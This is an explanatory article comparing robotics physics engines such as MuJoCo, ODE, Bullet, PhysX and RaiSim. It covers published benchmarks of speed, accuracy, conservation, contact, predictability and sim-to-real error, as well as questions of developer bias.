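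On the capsules, MuJoCo was the slowest engine and ODE was 6.6 times faster. This was because MuJoCo's standard solver built a matrix describing how a push at each contact accelerates the bodies at every other contact. For a pile of loose objects, this matrix tends to have few zeros, even though its input data are mostly zeros. In a separate test with 25 to 250 capsules, the computing time grew between the square and the cube of the number of capsules.

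MuJoCo also had an experimental sparse solver that avoided the matrix. Its running time grew in proportion to the number of capsules, and with 250 capsules it was 76 times faster than the standard solver. In preliminary tests, it still ran at about half the speed of the gaming engines. The main comparison did not use it, so the last row of the table shows MuJoCo at its worst.

### Consistency results

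When Erez and colleagues compared accuracy as well as speed, they found that MuJoCo did best on all four systems, by orders of magnitude. This included the capsules, where MuJoCo would have needed a timestep 6.6 times larger to match ODE's speed, but its results were consistent enough to make up for that. The paper's abstract is therefore misleading when it says the gaming engines won the gaming-related tests "without a clear leader among them". They won only on raw speed, and ODE was clearly the fastest, at almost four times the speed of second-place Havok.

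PhysX and Havok were the least consistent. Erez and colleagues took this as confirmation that game developers optimise for stability even if it reduces accuracy. ODE and Bullet became unstable on the grasp system at larger timesteps, so their curves for that system stop early.

The engines differed most on the planar chain, mostly because of the Runge-Kutta integrator. Because the chain moves smoothly, shrinking the time step h from 1 ms to 1/8 ms cuts the error of a first-order method by a factor of 8 and the error of a fourth-order method by a factor of about 4,000 (8⁴). Runge-Kutta gave no visible benefit on the three systems with contact.

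For example, suppose a foot moves down at 5 m/s and stops dead 3 ms into a 10 ms timestep, having travelled 15 mm. Runge-Kutta samples the velocity at the start of the step, twice in the middle and once at the end, with weights of 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6. Only the first sample is nonzero, so the method computes a distance of 5 × 10/6 ≈ 8.3 mm. It would compute the same distance if the foot had stopped after 1 ms or 4 ms, because it takes no samples between the start and the middle of the step. The error depends on when in the step the impact happens. Halving the timestep roughly halves the worst error, as it does with Euler, but Runge-Kutta takes four times as much computation per step.

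Contact solvers are also hard to combine with Runge-Kutta, because they compute the velocity at the end of a step directly, with impacts included, while Runge-Kutta needs accelerations. The testers divided the change in velocity by the timestep h and treated the result as an acceleration. For a foot that loses 5 m/s in one 10 ms step, that gives 500 m/s², and at half the timestep it gives 1,000 m/s². Because the impact has no true acceleration, these values don't converge as the timestep shrinks.

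### The grasp test

For the grasp, the testers also recorded a simpler result, the largest timestep at which the capsule was still in the hand at the end of the run. They wanted one test of a real robotic task, and grasping had caused trouble in the DARPA competition. It also needs no skilful controller, since constant springs are enough to close a hand. A skilful controller can hide differences between engines. Giovanni and Yin found in 2011 that a robust walking controller performed about equally well in ODE, Bullet, Havok and another engine, Vortex.

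| Engine | Largest timestep that held the capsule | Updates per simulated second | Approximate real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (Euler and Runge-Kutta) | 16 ms | 62.5 | 104 (Euler) |
| PhysX | 2 ms | 500 | 6 |
| ODE | 1/4 ms | 4,000 | 1.5 |
| Bullet | 1/32 ms | 32,000 | 0.09 |
| Havok | not tested | | |

The last column combines the timesteps with the raw speeds above, assuming that an update takes equally long at any h. On this estimate, MuJoCo could simulate the grasp at about 100 times real time, while Bullet needed eleven seconds of computing for one simulated second. The timestep limits are rough because the testers only tried timesteps that differed by factors of two. MuJoCo's true limit was between 16 and 32 ms and PhysX's was between 2 and 4 ms, so MuJoCo's eightfold advantage over PhysX could be anywhere from fourfold to sixteenfold.

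All four engines given this test held the capsule when the timestep was small enough. Erez and colleagues concluded that the engines' physics models agree on this grasp, and that an engine with too large a timestep is in effect simulating a different model, in which the hand cannot hold the capsule.

Part of the gap probably comes from the finger dampers. MuJoCo's built-in joint controller treats damping implicitly. For ODE and Bullet, the testers wrote their own controllers, and at least in Bullet these used explicit damping torques. Consider one joint with inertia I and a damper of strength B. With explicit damping, the torque depends on the old velocity v, so the new velocity is

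v′ = (1 − hB/I) v

Once hB/I exceeds 2, the velocity changes sign at every step and grows. A fingertip link of 10 g and 2 cm has an inertia of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ kg·m², which with the paper's damper gives a limit of about 0.5 ms. With implicit damping, the torque depends on the new velocity, and

v′ = v / (1 + hB/I)

which shrinks at any timestep. The spring then sets the limit. For a single joint with a spring of strength K, the motion stays stable as long as h²K < 4I + 2hB. For very light links this comes down to h < 2B/K, or 25 ms with the paper's values, which happens to lie between the 16 ms at which MuJoCo held the capsule and the 32 ms at which it did not.

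This calculation covers one joint on its own and cannot explain everything, since Bullet failed well below 0.5 ms. Erez and colleagues left open whether tuning could improve the gaming engines' results. Judging by the DARPA competition, they expected ODE to have trouble above 1 ms even with implicit damping, though that limit would still be four times better than the one they measured. Ten years later, Embley-Riches and colleagues still describe ODE as prone to instability on robots with many joints and as needing extensive tuning.

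### Energy and momentum

To test conservation, Erez and colleagues removed the floor and gravity from the humanoid model and called it the "astronaut". Its motors can twist its limbs, but with nothing to push against, its total linear and angular momentum must stay constant. In *Brax*, Freeman, Frey and colleagues (2021) repeated this test on their own engine, driving the limbs with random torques of about 0.5 N·m for one second. Energy is conserved only without motors, so for the energy test Erez and colleagues also switched off the motors, joint limits and contacts between limbs, and started the joints moving. The planar chain conserves energy and angular momentum without any changes to the model, but not linear momentum, because its fixed end pushes on the world.

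MuJoCo's Runge-Kutta integrator had the smallest energy drift by orders of magnitude, as theory predicts for the smooth motion in these tests. According to MuJoCo's developers, Runge-Kutta is qualitatively better on energy-conserving systems even when a single-step method uses a timestep four times smaller, which makes the computing time equal.

The results for angular momentum were mixed. ODE did very well on the astronaut test despite its first-order integrator. The testers thought this was probably because ODE treats the gyroscopic term semi-implicitly.

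The engines that use Cartesian coordinates conserved linear momentum better than MuJoCo, even when MuJoCo used Runge-Kutta integration. In Cartesian coordinates, total momentum is the sum of each body's mass times its stored velocity. A joint applies equal and opposite forces to its two bodies, so one body gains the momentum the other loses in each step. The total therefore stays the same even if the solver gets the size of the force wrong.

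An engine that uses joint coordinates computes the velocities of the limbs from the joint velocities and the current angles, which change during the step. Suppose two small 1 kg balls are joined by a light rod 1 m long, which initially lies along the y axis and turns at 10 rad/s. One ball moves at −5 m/s along x and the other at +5 m/s, so the total momentum is zero. The engine stores the velocity of the first ball and the turning rate of the rod. Initially, neither the ball's velocity along x nor the turning rate is changing, so after a 10 ms step the stored values are still −5 m/s and 10 rad/s. But the rod has turned by 0.1 radians, so the second ball's velocity along x relative to the first is now 10 × cos(0.1) ≈ 9.95 m/s. The balls therefore move at −5 and +4.95 m/s along x, and the pair has gained a momentum of −0.05 N·s without any external force. In the exact solution, they move at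 −4.975 and +4.975 m/s.

A Cartesian engine instead moves each ball in a straight line for 10 ms. This keeps the momentum at exactly zero but opens a gap of about 5 mm at the hinge that joins the rod to the first ball, which the joint correction then has to close. Joint coordinates keep the hinge closed but let the momentum drift.

Erez and colleagues observed that the Cartesian engines conserved linear momentum better at larger timesteps, the reverse of the usual pattern. The only errors left in the total momentum come from rounding, and fewer steps presumably mean fewer of them. A small drift matters little for a standing robot, which constantly exchanges momentum with the floor, but it matters more for a somersaulting creature, which has nothing to correct it until it lands. *Dojo* (2022), which presents another competing engine, also reports drift in MuJoCo on an astronaut test.

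### Objections to the study, and the replies

Erez and colleagues had built MuJoCo, one of the engines they compared. Their conflict of interest was also commercial. Chung and Pollard (2016), in *Predictable behavior during contact simulation*, note that Todorov had developed MuJoCo for a company, Roboti LLC, and that it was the only closed-source engine in their own comparison. Erez and colleagues disclosed the conflict in the paper. They said they had left out subjective criteria such as ease of use, and they offered their code to anyone who wanted to check or extend the results. Chung and Pollard used a modified version of it a year later. Erez and colleagues expected that if they proposed benchmarks for each developer to run, everyone would ignore the proposal.

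The offer of code does more to address doubts about the numbers than doubts about whether the tests favoured MuJoCo. Three of the four systems are jointed mechanisms, the kind the authors had designed MuJoCo to simulate. They also gave all engines the same timesteps and the same simple models, and they admitted that some of the features they left out might have helped an engine on robotics tasks. Chung and Pollard objected to uniform settings because the best settings for one engine may not suit another, so they tuned each engine separately.

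The study's results for Bullet and PhysX also reflect the use of Cartesian coordinates more than the engines themselves. Erez and colleagues tested Bullet's newer joint-coordinate method only on the planar chain and the astronaut. On the chain, this method ran 3.6 times faster than Bullet's Cartesian method, which cut MuJoCo's speed advantage over Bullet from about eleven times to three. This suggests that much of MuJoCo's advantage came from its choice of coordinates, which any developer could copy. They justified the gaps in testing by the shortcomings of Bullet's new method in contact and of PhysX's early articulations. These reasons were fair in 2015 but soon became outdated. Chung and Pollard ran Bullet's joint-coordinate method with contact, in a version released in January 2016.

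An engine can have a low consistency error and still be wrong, because the measure only compares the engine's own results at different timesteps. For example, the spinning 12 kg board should wobble, but an engine without the gyroscopic term keeps it spinning steadily at any timestep, so its consistency error is close to zero.

Soft contacts may distort the comparison in MuJoCo's favour. Contact forces build up gradually between soft surfaces, so a simulation can follow them more easily at large timesteps, even if the real surfaces are hard. *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025) gives an example of an error that rerunning a simulation at a smaller timestep may not reveal. A simulated four-legged robot's feet slid while it stood still in MuJoCo with default friction settings. Raising impratio, a setting that makes friction harder relative to the normal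 contact force, from 1 to 100 reduced the sliding, but the paper describes this improvement as a suspected sign of unrealistic traction.

ODE has the opposite distortion, because its contacts soften as the timestep h grows if ERP and CFM stay fixed. Their stiffness would fall by a factor of 2,048 between the reference run at 1/64 ms and the coarsest run at 32 ms. Unless the testers rescaled the two parameters for each run, part of ODE's consistency error comes from comparing stiff contacts with soft ones. The measurement is still useful in practice, since many users change only the timestep, but it doesn't isolate integrator error.

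Erez and colleagues concluded that MuJoCo was the most accurate engine on robot-like systems. They judged accuracy by how closely a simulation agreed with a finer run of the same engine and how well it obeyed conservation laws, and did not compare any simulation with a physical object. They left model error outside the paper's scope, writing that finding the right masses, friction coefficients and contact parameters for a real machine is generally harder than simulating it.

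They judged PhysX and Havok unsuitable for accurate robotics because of the missing gyroscopic term. An Nvidia developer, replying to lowellm in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Physics simulator options*, argued that the term is unlikely to make much difference in most robotics work, unless a robot has to catch spinning objects or operate in zero gravity. He added that PhysX did include it for articulations. The astronaut test takes place in zero gravity, so the omission affects it far more than it would affect a robot arm on a table.

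Havok's results are the least complete. It has no result in the grasp test because it lacked a working joint controller. The speed chart still lists 3.7 thousand updates per second for Havok on that system, but it is unclear what the simulated hand was doing in that run. The testers also knew of a possible way to add the gyroscopic forces manually, which a Havok engineer had suggested on a forum, but their verdict applies to the engine without that addition.

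## Do other benchmarks of speed, energy and contact agree?

Other benchmarks agree with the 2015 comparison that MuJoCo simulates jointed robots quickly, that its Runge-Kutta integrator conserves energy best in smooth motion, and that Cartesian coordinates help an engine conserve linear momentum. The benchmarks disagree about contact, where MuJoCo ranks anywhere from first to joint last depending on the task, settings and version.

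### The benchmarks and their authors

Boeing and Bräunl (2007) compared seven engines, including Bullet, ODE and PhysX (then called NovodeX), on integration, materials, joints, collisions and stacking. According to Chung and Pollard, Boeing and Bräunl found no engine best at everything but rated Bullet the best open-source engine overall for games. Hummel, Wolff and colleagues (2012) describe this evaluation as qualitative, so it can't settle disagreements about numbers.

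Hummel and colleagues ran six tests to find an engine for assembling parts in virtual reality. They tested Bullet, ODE, PhysX, Havok and Newton Game Dynamics, which is unrelated to the newer GPU simulator Newton. They found no engine that was best overall either, but suggested that PhysX and Havok may lose accuracy because their developers optimise for stability and speed. Erez and colleagues came to the same view three years later.

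*Comparison of Rigid Body Dynamic Simulators for Robotic Simulation in Gazebo* (Peters and Hsu, 2014) tested the four engines that Gazebo offers on tumbling boxes, oscillating springs, a stack of boxes and a walking Atlas humanoid.

Dongho Kang and Jemin Hwangbo of ETH Zurich, who developed the competing engine RaiSim, created SimBenchmark (2018). Like Erez and colleagues, they judged each engine by its whole speed-accuracy curve. When a single body had only a few contacts, they used its exact calculated motion as the reference. In the other tests, they measured energy, momentum or overlap between bodies.

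Körber, Lange and colleagues tested whole simulators on tasks from industrial automation in *Comparing Popular Simulation Environments in the Scope of Robotics and Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They report no business or financial ties to any of the developers.

| Benchmark | Testers | Engines or simulators | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Hsu, 2014 | Gazebo team | ODE, Bullet, DART, Simbody | Tumbling, springs, stacking, walking |
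| Chung and Pollard, 2016 | Carnegie Mellon University | Bullet 2.83.7, DART 5.1.1, MuJoCo 1.22, ODE 0.14 | A cube rolling down slopes and on flat ground |
| SimBenchmark, 2018 | RaiSim's developers | RaiSim, Bullet 2.88, ODE 0.15.2, MuJoCo 1.5, DART 6.4 | Seven tests of contact, speed, momentum and energy |
| Körber and colleagues, 2021 | German Aerospace Center and a Hamburg research institute | Gazebo 11.1, MuJoCo 200, PyBullet 2.8.4, Webots R2020b | Stacking cylinders with a robot arm; 216 falling spheres |

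Kang and Hwangbo summarised their results as ratings, where more plus signs are better. A dash means that they left the engine out or that its model could not reproduce the motion.

| SimBenchmark test | RaiSim | Bullet | ODE | MuJoCo | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling (sliding friction) | ++ | +++ | – | + | – |
| Bouncing | ++++ | ++ | +++ | – | + |
| 666 balls, overlap | +++ | + | ++ | + | + |
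| 666 balls, elastic | ++++ | ++ | +++ | – | + |
| Standing ANYmal robots, speed | +++++ | +++ | + | ++++ | ++ |
| ANYmal, momentum | +++ | ++ | +++++ | ++++ (Runge-Kutta), ++ (Euler) | + |
| ANYmal, energy | ++++ | +++ | ++ | +++++ (Runge-Kutta), +++ (Euler) | + |

### Speed

Körber and colleagues simulated a UR10e, an industrial arm, with a three-fingered gripper that picks up small cylinders and stacks them. At a timestep of 1 ms, MuJoCo ran this task 3.5 times as fast as PyBullet. When they dropped 216 spheres onto a frictionless floor, PyBullet was 1.6 times as fast as MuJoCo. Erez and colleagues had also found that MuJoCo was faster than Bullet for jointed robots but slower for loose objects.

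In 2015, Erez and colleagues measured ODE at about twice Bullet's speed on the humanoid. In SimBenchmark's 2018 *ANYmal PD control test*, where four-legged robots stand on flat ground, ODE was the slowest engine and Bullet came third. The version of Bullet tested explains most of this reversal. The 2015 figure is for Bullet's Cartesian method, whereas Kang and Hwangbo used joint coordinates, which Le Lidec and colleagues report have since become Bullet's default. ANYmal has 12 hinges between 13 moving bodies, so ODE, which works in Cartesian coordinates, handles 78 degrees of freedom and 60 joint constraints, while an engine with joint coordinates handles only 18 degrees of freedom.

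ODE did better on loose boxes. Peters and Hsu stacked boxes with very different inertias, and ODE took 0.4 seconds to compute each simulated second, Bullet 0.5, DART 1.1 and Simbody more than 100. Simbody was probably slow because it varies its step size. ODE was also fastest in the 2015 test with 27 capsules, but its lead over Bullet was larger there, at more than five times the speed.

The largest disagreement with the 2015 results is over how long a timestep an engine can tolerate. Körber and colleagues ran the stacking task at timesteps from 1 ms upwards. The task lasts 279 simulated seconds and ends with a tower of seven cylinders. They counted a run as valid if every tracked cylinder stayed within 1 cm of its target.

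| Simulator | Real-time factor at 1 ms, arm | Real-time factor at 1 ms, spheres | Largest valid timestep | Estimated fastest valid real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gazebo (ODE by default) | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1 ms | 4 |
| MuJoCo | 2.8 | 0.8 | 3 ms | 8 |
| PyBullet | 0.8 | 1.3 | 7 ms, with a failure at 4 ms | 6 |
| Webots (modified ODE) | 1.7 | 1.2 | 48 ms | 80 |

The speeds come from a workstation. The last column multiplies the arm's speed at a 1 ms timestep by the largest valid timestep, because Körber and colleagues found that speed rises in proportion to the timestep. Gazebo's speeds make it look slightly better than it is, because it used more than two processor cores while the others used about one.

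In the 2015 grasp test, MuJoCo held the capsule at timesteps up to 16 ms and Bullet only up to 1/32 ms. Here PyBullet tolerated a longer timestep than MuJoCo. The tasks are very different, since a capsule that shifted in the hand still counted as held in 2015, but here a run failed if the cylinder shifted by more than 1 cm. Bullet had also changed, and PyBullet used a joint position controller in this task, while the 2015 test used explicit damping torques for Bullet, which become unstable on light fingers.

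ODE has both the best and the worst result in the table, with a limit of 48 ms in Webots and 1 ms in Gazebo. Gazebo normally uses ODE's iterative QuickStep solver, and Körber and colleagues controlled its gripper with torques from a separate program that they had to tune by hand. The fingers became unstable at 2 ms. Webots uses its own version of ODE with the large-matrix solver, and a position controller held the gripper steady. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered most, but a benchmark that listed the engine only as "ODE" could have reported either limit.

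Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) again found, in *GPUSimBench*, that the ranking on GPUs depends on the scene. They measured total updates per second across all the copies of a scene that a simulator could run at once on one RTX 5070. For a Franka robot arm making random movements, Genesis reached 11.1 million, MuJoCo Warp 3.5 million, and Nvidia's Isaac Lab, which runs on PhysX, 1.9 million. For 27 falling cubes, Isaac Lab reached 472,000, MuJoCo Warp 166,000 and Genesis 22,000. ManiSkill also runs on PhysX but was 12 times slower than Isaac Lab on the arm, so these speeds depend on the whole simulator, not just its engine.

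### Energy and momentum

In SimBenchmark's ANYmal energy test, Kang and Hwangbo dropped the simulated ANYmal robot with its motors, joint damping, joint limits and contacts switched off. MuJoCo's Runge-Kutta integrator conserved energy best, as it had in 2015. Among the Euler integrators, RaiSim's conserved energy best, and it ran five to seven times as fast as MuJoCo's Euler integrator, Bullet and DART.

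The choice of test probably helped RaiSim. Gravity accelerates every part of a falling robot equally, so if the robot starts at rest its legs don't swing and it falls like a stone. Because semi-implicit Euler uses the new speed for the whole step, it gets the distance slightly wrong. After n steps the robot's speed is exactly right, at gnh, but it has fallen ½gh²n(n + 1) when it should have fallen ½gh²n². It has therefore lost too much potential energy, and the error after a time t is

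½ g² h t per kilogram.

At h = 1 ms, the energy error in free fall is 0.048 joules per kilogram after one second, or 0.1% of the kinetic energy. RaiSim uses a midpoint version of Euler, which moves the robot at the average of its old and new speeds. This gives exactly the right distance under constant gravity, so the error disappears. The advantage may not carry over to a robot with swinging legs, because the accelerations change during the step.

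In SimBenchmark's ANYmal momentum test, ODE came first despite being very slow. Kang and Hwangbo attribute this to its Cartesian coordinates. Erez and colleagues had found the same advantage without contact, and the ANYmal test shows that it also holds with frictionless collisions. MuJoCo's Runge-Kutta integrator came second, even though it relies on smooth motion, which impacts interrupt.

Collisions can also add energy. In SimBenchmark's *Bouncing test*, objects should rebound without losing or gaining energy, but their energy gradually rose in the engines tested because of errors in the contact impulse. To send a ball of mass m back at its incoming speed v, the floor must supply an impulse of 2mv. If the impulse is always 0.1% too large, the ball gains 0.2% in speed and 0.4% in energy at each bounce, which compounds to about 49% more energy after 100 bounces. Kang and Hwangbo left MuJoCo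 out of this test because they could not set how bouncy its contacts are.

Peters and Hsu simulated boxes measuring 1 by 4 by 9 units flying freely and spinning mainly about the axis parallel to the side of length 4. Rotation about this axis is unstable because the box's inertia about it lies between its inertias about the other two. Given the box's proportions, a slight wobble grows about 125-fold in each full turn, so the box soon tumbles. An engine without the gyroscopic term would not reproduce this tumbling. Peters and Hsu recorded the largest error in angular momentum and in the path of the box's centre for different timesteps and numbers of boxes.

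### Friction and overlap

SimBenchmark's *Rolling test* shows how much the direction of a push can matter. Kang and Hwangbo placed 25 loose 1 kg balls on a 10 kg box and pushed the box diagonally with 150 N. The friction coefficient between the box and the ground was 0.4, so with a total mass of 35 kg, Coulomb friction can resist at most 137 N and the box should slide.

In ODE and DART, the box did not move under a diagonal push of 150 N, although the friction limit was 137 N. Both engines limit friction separately along two axes, and the push had a component of only 106 N along each. When Kang and Hwangbo pointed the same push along one axis, the box slid. The error appears only for diagonal pushes between 137 and 194 N, so a test with a weaker or stronger push would have missed it.

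Bullet computed the sliding most accurately. Körber and colleagues note that PyBullet uses a cone-shaped friction limit by default, which is more accurate than a pyramid but slower, and suggest that this partly explains its low speed in their tests. In MuJoCo the objects jittered, and the jitter grew with the timestep. Kang and Hwangbo attribute the jitter to the soft contact model.

The settings matter more than the engine in SimBenchmark's *666 test*, which measures how far a mass of balls sink into one another on contact. Bullet did badly, but Kang and Hwangbo had switched off its error correction by setting ERP to zero, so nothing pushed overlapping balls apart. Without that correction, if a solver stops early and leaves two balls approaching each other at 1 mm/s, they sink another millimetre into each other every second. Kang and Hwangbo show on their settings page that a non-zero ERP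 greatly reduces the overlap, so Bullet's rating describes a setup that few users have.

SimBenchmark sets error correction, softness and damping to zero in most tests. But for the standing robots, Kang and Hwangbo used the error reduction parameter (ERP) and other settings to keep one contact per foot. They still could not test more than 25 robots in Bullet, because inaccurate contact impulses kept the robots from standing.

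SimBenchmark gave MuJoCo its joint-lowest rating for overlap, although Erez and colleagues had ranked it first even on loose capsules. Their ranking used consistency error, which compares runs at different timesteps. MuJoCo's soft contacts let bodies sink into each other by about the same amount at small and larger timesteps, so the overlap cancels out of that error. SimBenchmark's standard is rigid bodies, so all of the overlap counts as error.

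### Predictability

Chung and Pollard asked whether a small change in the starting conditions leads to an orderly change in the result. They began with a case they could solve by hand, a cube with 1 m edges rolling over its edges down a slope. If the cube neither slides nor bounces, it keeps exactly a quarter of its turning speed at each impact. By their equations, on a 21° slope the cube should hit the ground at 4.1 rad/s and begin its next roll at 1.0 rad/s. It needs 1.3 rad/s to get over the edge, so it should roll once and stop. In ODE, it lost too little speed at the impact and rolled twice.

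They repeated this on 31 slopes from 0° to 30°, at a timestep of 1 ms, and searched for the settings that let each engine match the correct number of rolls without the cube wobbling sideways. Bullet's joint-coordinate method matched the number of rolls most often, but its cube wobbled. MuJoCo with Euler best balanced matching the rolls and limiting the wobble. With Bullet's Cartesian method, the cube oddly lost most of its speed at the first impact on the 26° slope.

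MuJoCo also depended least on its settings. With the worst settings Chung and Pollard tried, the cube's axis tilted by an average of 0.4° in MuJoCo with Runge-Kutta and 1.2° with Euler, against 25° in ODE and 64° in Cartesian Bullet. DART's worst figure was 4.6°, but this is weaker evidence because they could vary only its friction coefficient and so tried three settings, compared with hundreds for MuJoCo and ODE.

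They then simulated the cube on flat ground with the tuned engines. They pushed the centre of its top face for a tenth of a second, varied the strength and direction of the push, and recorded which face ended on top. Ideally, the outcomes form clear regions, so that a slightly harder push changes the result only at a boundary. ODE and DART came closest to this. Cartesian Bullet was the least predictable, and in one run the cube came to rest balanced on an edge.

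MuJoCo did poorly on flat ground because the search had halved its contact damping to match the slope, which made the cube bounce too much. When Chung and Pollard restored the default damping in the Runge-Kutta version, the outcomes became much more regular, but the cube matched fewer of the calculated rolls on the slopes. This one setting was enough to move MuJoCo from near the top to near the bottom in this comparison. Chung and Pollard suspect a general trade-off between accuracy and predictability.

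The differences were harder to see with a walking robot. Peters and Hsu ran the same controller for the Atlas robot in all the engines and found that the trajectories looked similar. They said it was hard to conclude more without checking the results against the real robot. The controller may have hidden the differences, as a robust controller apparently did in Giovanni and Yin's 2011 study.

GPU simulators add a different source of unpredictability. Zhang and colleagues rolled a steel ball into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 cm wide, in 16 identical copies of the scene, with all deliberate randomness switched off. In Isaac Lab, the cubes' final positions differed by an average of 4.2 cm between copies, but repeating the run gave the same results. In MuJoCo Warp, the positions differed by 4.6 cm between copies and 2.2 cm between repeated runs. MJX, a version of MuJoCo written in the programming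 framework JAX, showed neither difference.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the order in which a GPU adds numbers. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding drops the 1, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. The order can depend on which calculation finishes first. Collisions amplify these tiny differences until they affect where a cube lands. MuJoCo Warp and MJX are meant to simulate the same physics, so this kind of predictability depends on an engine's implementation as well as its contact model.

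### Do developers' benchmarks favour their own engines?

Kaup, Wolff and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Nine Physics Engines for Reinforcement Learning Research*, warn that performance comparisons often come from engine developers and can be biased. The results fit this concern. In the 2015 comparison by MuJoCo's developers, MuJoCo had the best combination of speed and consistency on all four systems. In SimBenchmark, RaiSim came first in four of seven tests and MuJoCo in one. In outside tests, MuJoCo won one of Chung and Pollard's two and tolerated only the third-longest timestep of the four simulators Körber and colleagues ran.

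This doesn't prove bias, because the tasks and versions also changed. The strongest evidence for MuJoCo comes from Kang and Hwangbo, who had an incentive to make their competing engine, RaiSim, look good. They still rated MuJoCo second for speed on ANYmal and first for energy, and reported that RaiSim did worse than Bullet on sliding and worse than ODE on momentum. RaiSim's wins are harder to accept because only their laboratory had access to the unreleased engine, so nobody else could check the results.

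Developers can make their engine look better without changing any numbers, by choosing a scene that suits it. Genesis's developers took the speed figure for their launch from a Franka arm in a static setting. Zhang and colleagues, who were not presenting an engine of their own, confirmed that Genesis was fastest on a moving Franka arm, but found it 21 times slower than Isaac Lab on falling cubes. The launch figure would have been little help to someone who needed to simulate a bin of loose parts.

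MotrixSim's *Case Comparison* tests this newer simulator against MuJoCo on Newton's cradle, the row of hanging balls that pass on an impact. The scene depends on hard, elastic contact, which MotrixSim's developers say only their engine supports. But their *Grasp Contact Mechanics Benchmark* also includes a result that doesn't favor MotrixSim. With friction at 90% of the level needed to hold an object, the object slipped 154.2 mm in MotrixSim and 153.5 mm in MuJoCo.

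A comparison can still draw objections when it leaves out the engine its designers favour. In an old thread on the Bullet forum, *Interesting, bit outdated Physics Engine comparison paper*, one poster objected to a comparison because its tests were designed by people close to CMLabs, the maker of the engine Vortex. They had praised Vortex as superior to all its rivals but had not tested it. Chung and Pollard also had some help from a developer, as MuJoCo's team gave them a trial licence, advice and its test code.

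Independent testers have a different weakness in that they know the engines less well. In *diff-sim benchmark*, a test of how accurately engines compute derivatives, passing Newton a positive number for gravity made objects fall upwards. The tester caught the mistake only because a pendulum moved differently in the other engines. Körber and colleagues acknowledge that an expert could have improved their results, but argue that their own experience is closer to that of most users. Their 1 ms limit for Gazebo is therefore informative for someone setting up a first simulation, but it is much weaker evidence of what ODE can do when its developers choose the settings.

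## Which engine comes closest to measurements of real objects and robots?

No engine comes closest on every task, and tuning the engines' parameters can reverse their ranking. The benchmarks discussed so far did not compare engines with real objects, so they could not measure model error, the part of an engine's error that a smaller timestep doesn't remove. To measure it, researchers record a real motion, start each engine from the same state, give it the same commands, and compare the simulated path with the recorded one.

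Such a test can use an engine's default settings or settings fitted to the recording. Default settings are guesses, so the test measures those guesses along with the engine. Fitting uses an algorithm to search for the parameters that best reproduce the recording, so the test comes closer to measuring what the engine can do. But fitting can also hide errors, for example when extra friction makes up for an engine removing too little energy at an impact.

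### A robot arm with default settings

Collins, Howard and Leitner (2018), in *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks*, tested seven combinations of simulator and engine against a Kinova Mico, a small arm with six joints. Twenty-four cameras tracked markers on its wrist to within 1 mm. The arm turned one joint by 100 degrees, then moved two joints back and forth for 20 seconds, and finally pushed an 88 g plastic cube across a table. They repeated each task 20 times. They left most settings at their defaults to see how well a simulation works without an expert.

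The scores below add up the wrist's distance from its recorded position over all time points, so they are useful only for comparing engines.

| Simulator and engine | One joint | Two joints | Pushing the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyBullet | 18.4 | 7.0 | 20.1 |
| V-REP, Newton Game Dynamics | 18.8 | 5.6 | 21.1 |
| V-REP, Vortex | 18.9 | 5.7 | 21.1 |
| MuJoCo | 24.2 | 49.4 | 23.5 |
| V-REP, Bullet 2.83 | 26.7 | 80.0 | 25.2 |
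| V-REP, Bullet 2.78 | 27.4 | 81.2 | 25.0 |
| V-REP, ODE | unstable | unstable | unstable |

Bullet appears near both the top and the bottom of the ranking. PyBullet ran it with a 10 ms timestep and V-REP with a 50 ms timestep, and the simulators also differ in other defaults. ODE failed because parts of the simulated arm apparently collided with one another.

MuJoCo's total error was twice PyBullet's, even though it ran with a timestep of only 0.1 ms. It followed the real arm well on the way down but fell behind when lifting against gravity. The motor settings could explain this. A simple velocity-controlled motor applies a torque equal to a gain times the difference between the commanded and actual speeds. With a gain of 50 N·m·s/rad, it needs a difference of 0.1 rad/s to hold up a load of 5 N·m, so the arm rises about 6 degrees per second too slowly at any timestep.

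The real cube slid 9.75 cm and turned by less than one degree. The simulated cube moved 11.4 cm in MuJoCo and 8.7 cm in V-REP's Bullet 2.83, but it also tipped 90 degrees in both. In PyBullet, the gripper passed over the cube without touching it. PyBullet still has the lowest error on this task because the error is measured only at the wrist.

The team then built a larger public dataset, described in *Benchmarking Simulated Robotic Manipulation through a Real World Dataset* (Collins, McVicar and colleagues, 2019). It contains two arm movements and eight tasks in which the arm pushes or rolls a cube, cylinder, cone or cuboid, each in plastic and in wood. The team repeated each task twenty times, which shows how much the real results vary. The wooden cylinder, for example, rolled for 64 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12. An engine whose prediction falls within that spread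 is about as accurate as the data can show.

### Tuning the engines to the recordings

Collins, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning*, fitted PyBullet and four engines in V-REP to these ten tasks. They used differential evolution, which keeps a population of parameter sets, mixes and perturbs them to make new ones, and replaces an old set whenever the new set made from it matches the recording better. They tuned 31 parameters that all the engines share, including masses, friction, joint speed limits and the timestep. They measured error as the wrist's average distance from its recorded path plus the distance between the object's simulated and real resting places.

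| Task | Best engine with default settings | Best engine after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple arm movement | Newton, 14.4 cm | Newton, 9.7 cm |
| Complex arm movement | Newton, 11.5 cm | Newton, 9.8 cm |
| Plastic cube | PyBullet, 17.6 cm | Bullet 2.78, 5.0 cm |
| Wooden cube | ODE, 16.7 cm | Bullet 2.83, 6.3 cm |
| Plastic cylinder | ODE, 29.1 cm | PyBullet, 5.1 cm |
| Wooden cylinder | ODE, 59.7 cm | PyBullet, 5.5 cm |
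| Plastic cone | PyBullet, 17.8 cm | Bullet 2.78, 5.5 cm |
| Wooden cone | PyBullet, 21.3 cm | PyBullet, 4.4 cm |
| Plastic cuboid | ODE, 11.7 cm | ODE, 5.2 cm |
| Wooden cuboid | ODE, 10.7 cm | ODE, 5.0 cm |

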